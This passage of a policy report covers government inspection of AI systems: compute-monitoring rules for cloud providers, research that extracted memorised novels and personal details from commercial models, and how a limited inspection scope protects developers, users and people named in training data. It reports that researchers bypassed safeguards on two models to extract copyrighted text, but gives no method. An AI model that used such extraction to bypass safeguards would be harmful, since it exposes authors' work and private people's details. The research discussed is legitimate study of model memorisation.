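Some proposals would have governments monitor the computers that developers rent rather than inspect the developers themselves. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department drafted a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have included customers' names, payment details and internet addresses. A year later, the Trump administration revoked one of the executive orders behind the draft.

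Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, distinguishes between two kinds of information such a rule might require. A cloud company can usually measure how much computing power a customer used and for how long. It can't tell from those figures whether the resulting model is good at hacking, and might have to examine the customer's data to find out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell services designed to prevent the cloud company from seeing that data, by letting customers keep their own encryption keys or by hiding the data while a program runs.

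Lu argues that forcing a cloud company to read customers' protected data could be an unconstitutional search, and that ordering it to write decryption tools would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. *Chatrie*, which came after her article, strengthens the first argument. Thieves could also use any means of access that a company built for the government. Reports limited to computing power and training time avoid most of these problems but reveal much less about the danger.

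### Text that models have memorised

A model can store passages of its training data in its weights, and people who query it can sometimes extract those passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8 percent of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

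Gemini and Grok produced the text when asked, but the researchers had to bypass safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1. Extracting the novel from Claude cost about $120. Most attempts on other books recovered 10 percent or less, and the researchers got nothing from a novel published after the models' training data ended. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. Developers have since released much newer models.

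These researchers had only black-box access. An inspector who holds the weights can also retrain the model, which can make it reproduce text it had already memorised. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that retrained models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some books, but Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers the measurement invalid.

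The disputed paper counted any match of five words or more, whereas researchers normally require about 37. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" could appear by chance, especially when the model writes 100 versions of each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the text, which might have revealed some of the wording. Cooper's criticism of the headline figure is convincing because the paper did not test the models on books they had never seen. But Cooper accepts that some models memorise enormous amounts of copyrighted text and that retraining can reveal it.

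A novelist risks losing sales rather than privacy, since a published book is already public. People whose private details ended up in the training data have more to fear from exposure. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2 to reproduce a real person's name, email address and phone number. The inspector in the ibuprofen case might likewise ask about painkillers and get part of an old forum post in which someone described their illness under their own name.

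Writers may want inspectors to search more thoroughly for memorised books. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two US copyright cases, judges remarked that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. An inspector with the weights could find out whether they can. A scope that forbade any search for memorised books would protect the developer from the writers' claims, so the approver should be wary if a developer asks for one. The weights may also legally be a copy of the books. A German court took that view of memorised text in a case against OpenAI, and its ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If the ruling stands, a regulator that copies a model's weights may be copying the books as well.

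US law recognises no privacy right for the model itself. The Fourth Amendment protects "the people", so anyone who objected to an inspection of Larch 3 would have to rely on the rights of its developer, its users or others whose information it holds.

### Where a stated scope helps

A stated scope works best for information that an inspector can avoid seeing. It does much less for information that comes with the weights.

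| Whose information | What a stated scope can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: training methods and plans | Keep them from inspectors who don't need them | Limits on working for competitors |
| Developer: weights | Forbid copying, but not prevent theft | Inspection on the developer's computers, strong security |
| Users: conversations | Limit the topic, dates and number, and exclude names | Removal of personal details, early deletion |
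| Cloud customers: data and models | Restrict reports to computing power and time | Encryption that the cloud company can't undo |
| Writers and people named in training data: memorised text | Ban deliberate extraction, but not accidental disclosure | Removal of personal data before training, filters on what inspectors see |

In the ibuprofen case, a scope that limited the inspector to a random sample of 2,000 of the 200,000 conversations could keep nearly all the users' conversations private. If 5 percent of the conversations contain false reassurance, a sample of that size will usually give an estimate within one percentage point of the true figure. A ban on reading the other conversations must also cover the activations they produced, since software can recover the text from those.

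Using software to remove personal details would protect the people in the sample imperfectly. If 200 of the 2,000 conversations each contain one identifying detail and the software catches 95 percent of those details, ten people would still be identifiable. The software may also miss clues that aren't names, such as a man's remark that he is the only vet on a small island. The inspector's access therefore still needs a use limit that forbids trying to identify users.

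Nobody can inspect or steal records that no longer exist. In July 2025, Google moved Location History onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. A chatbot company whose models run on its own servers can't keep conversations only on users' devices, but it can delete them sooner than the records of its internal agents, which it may need to trace an incident like the Hugging Face breach. A court can still prevent deletion. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its output logs, including chats that users had deleted. The court later relaxed the order, but the chats OpenAI had already preserved remained available for the lawsuit.
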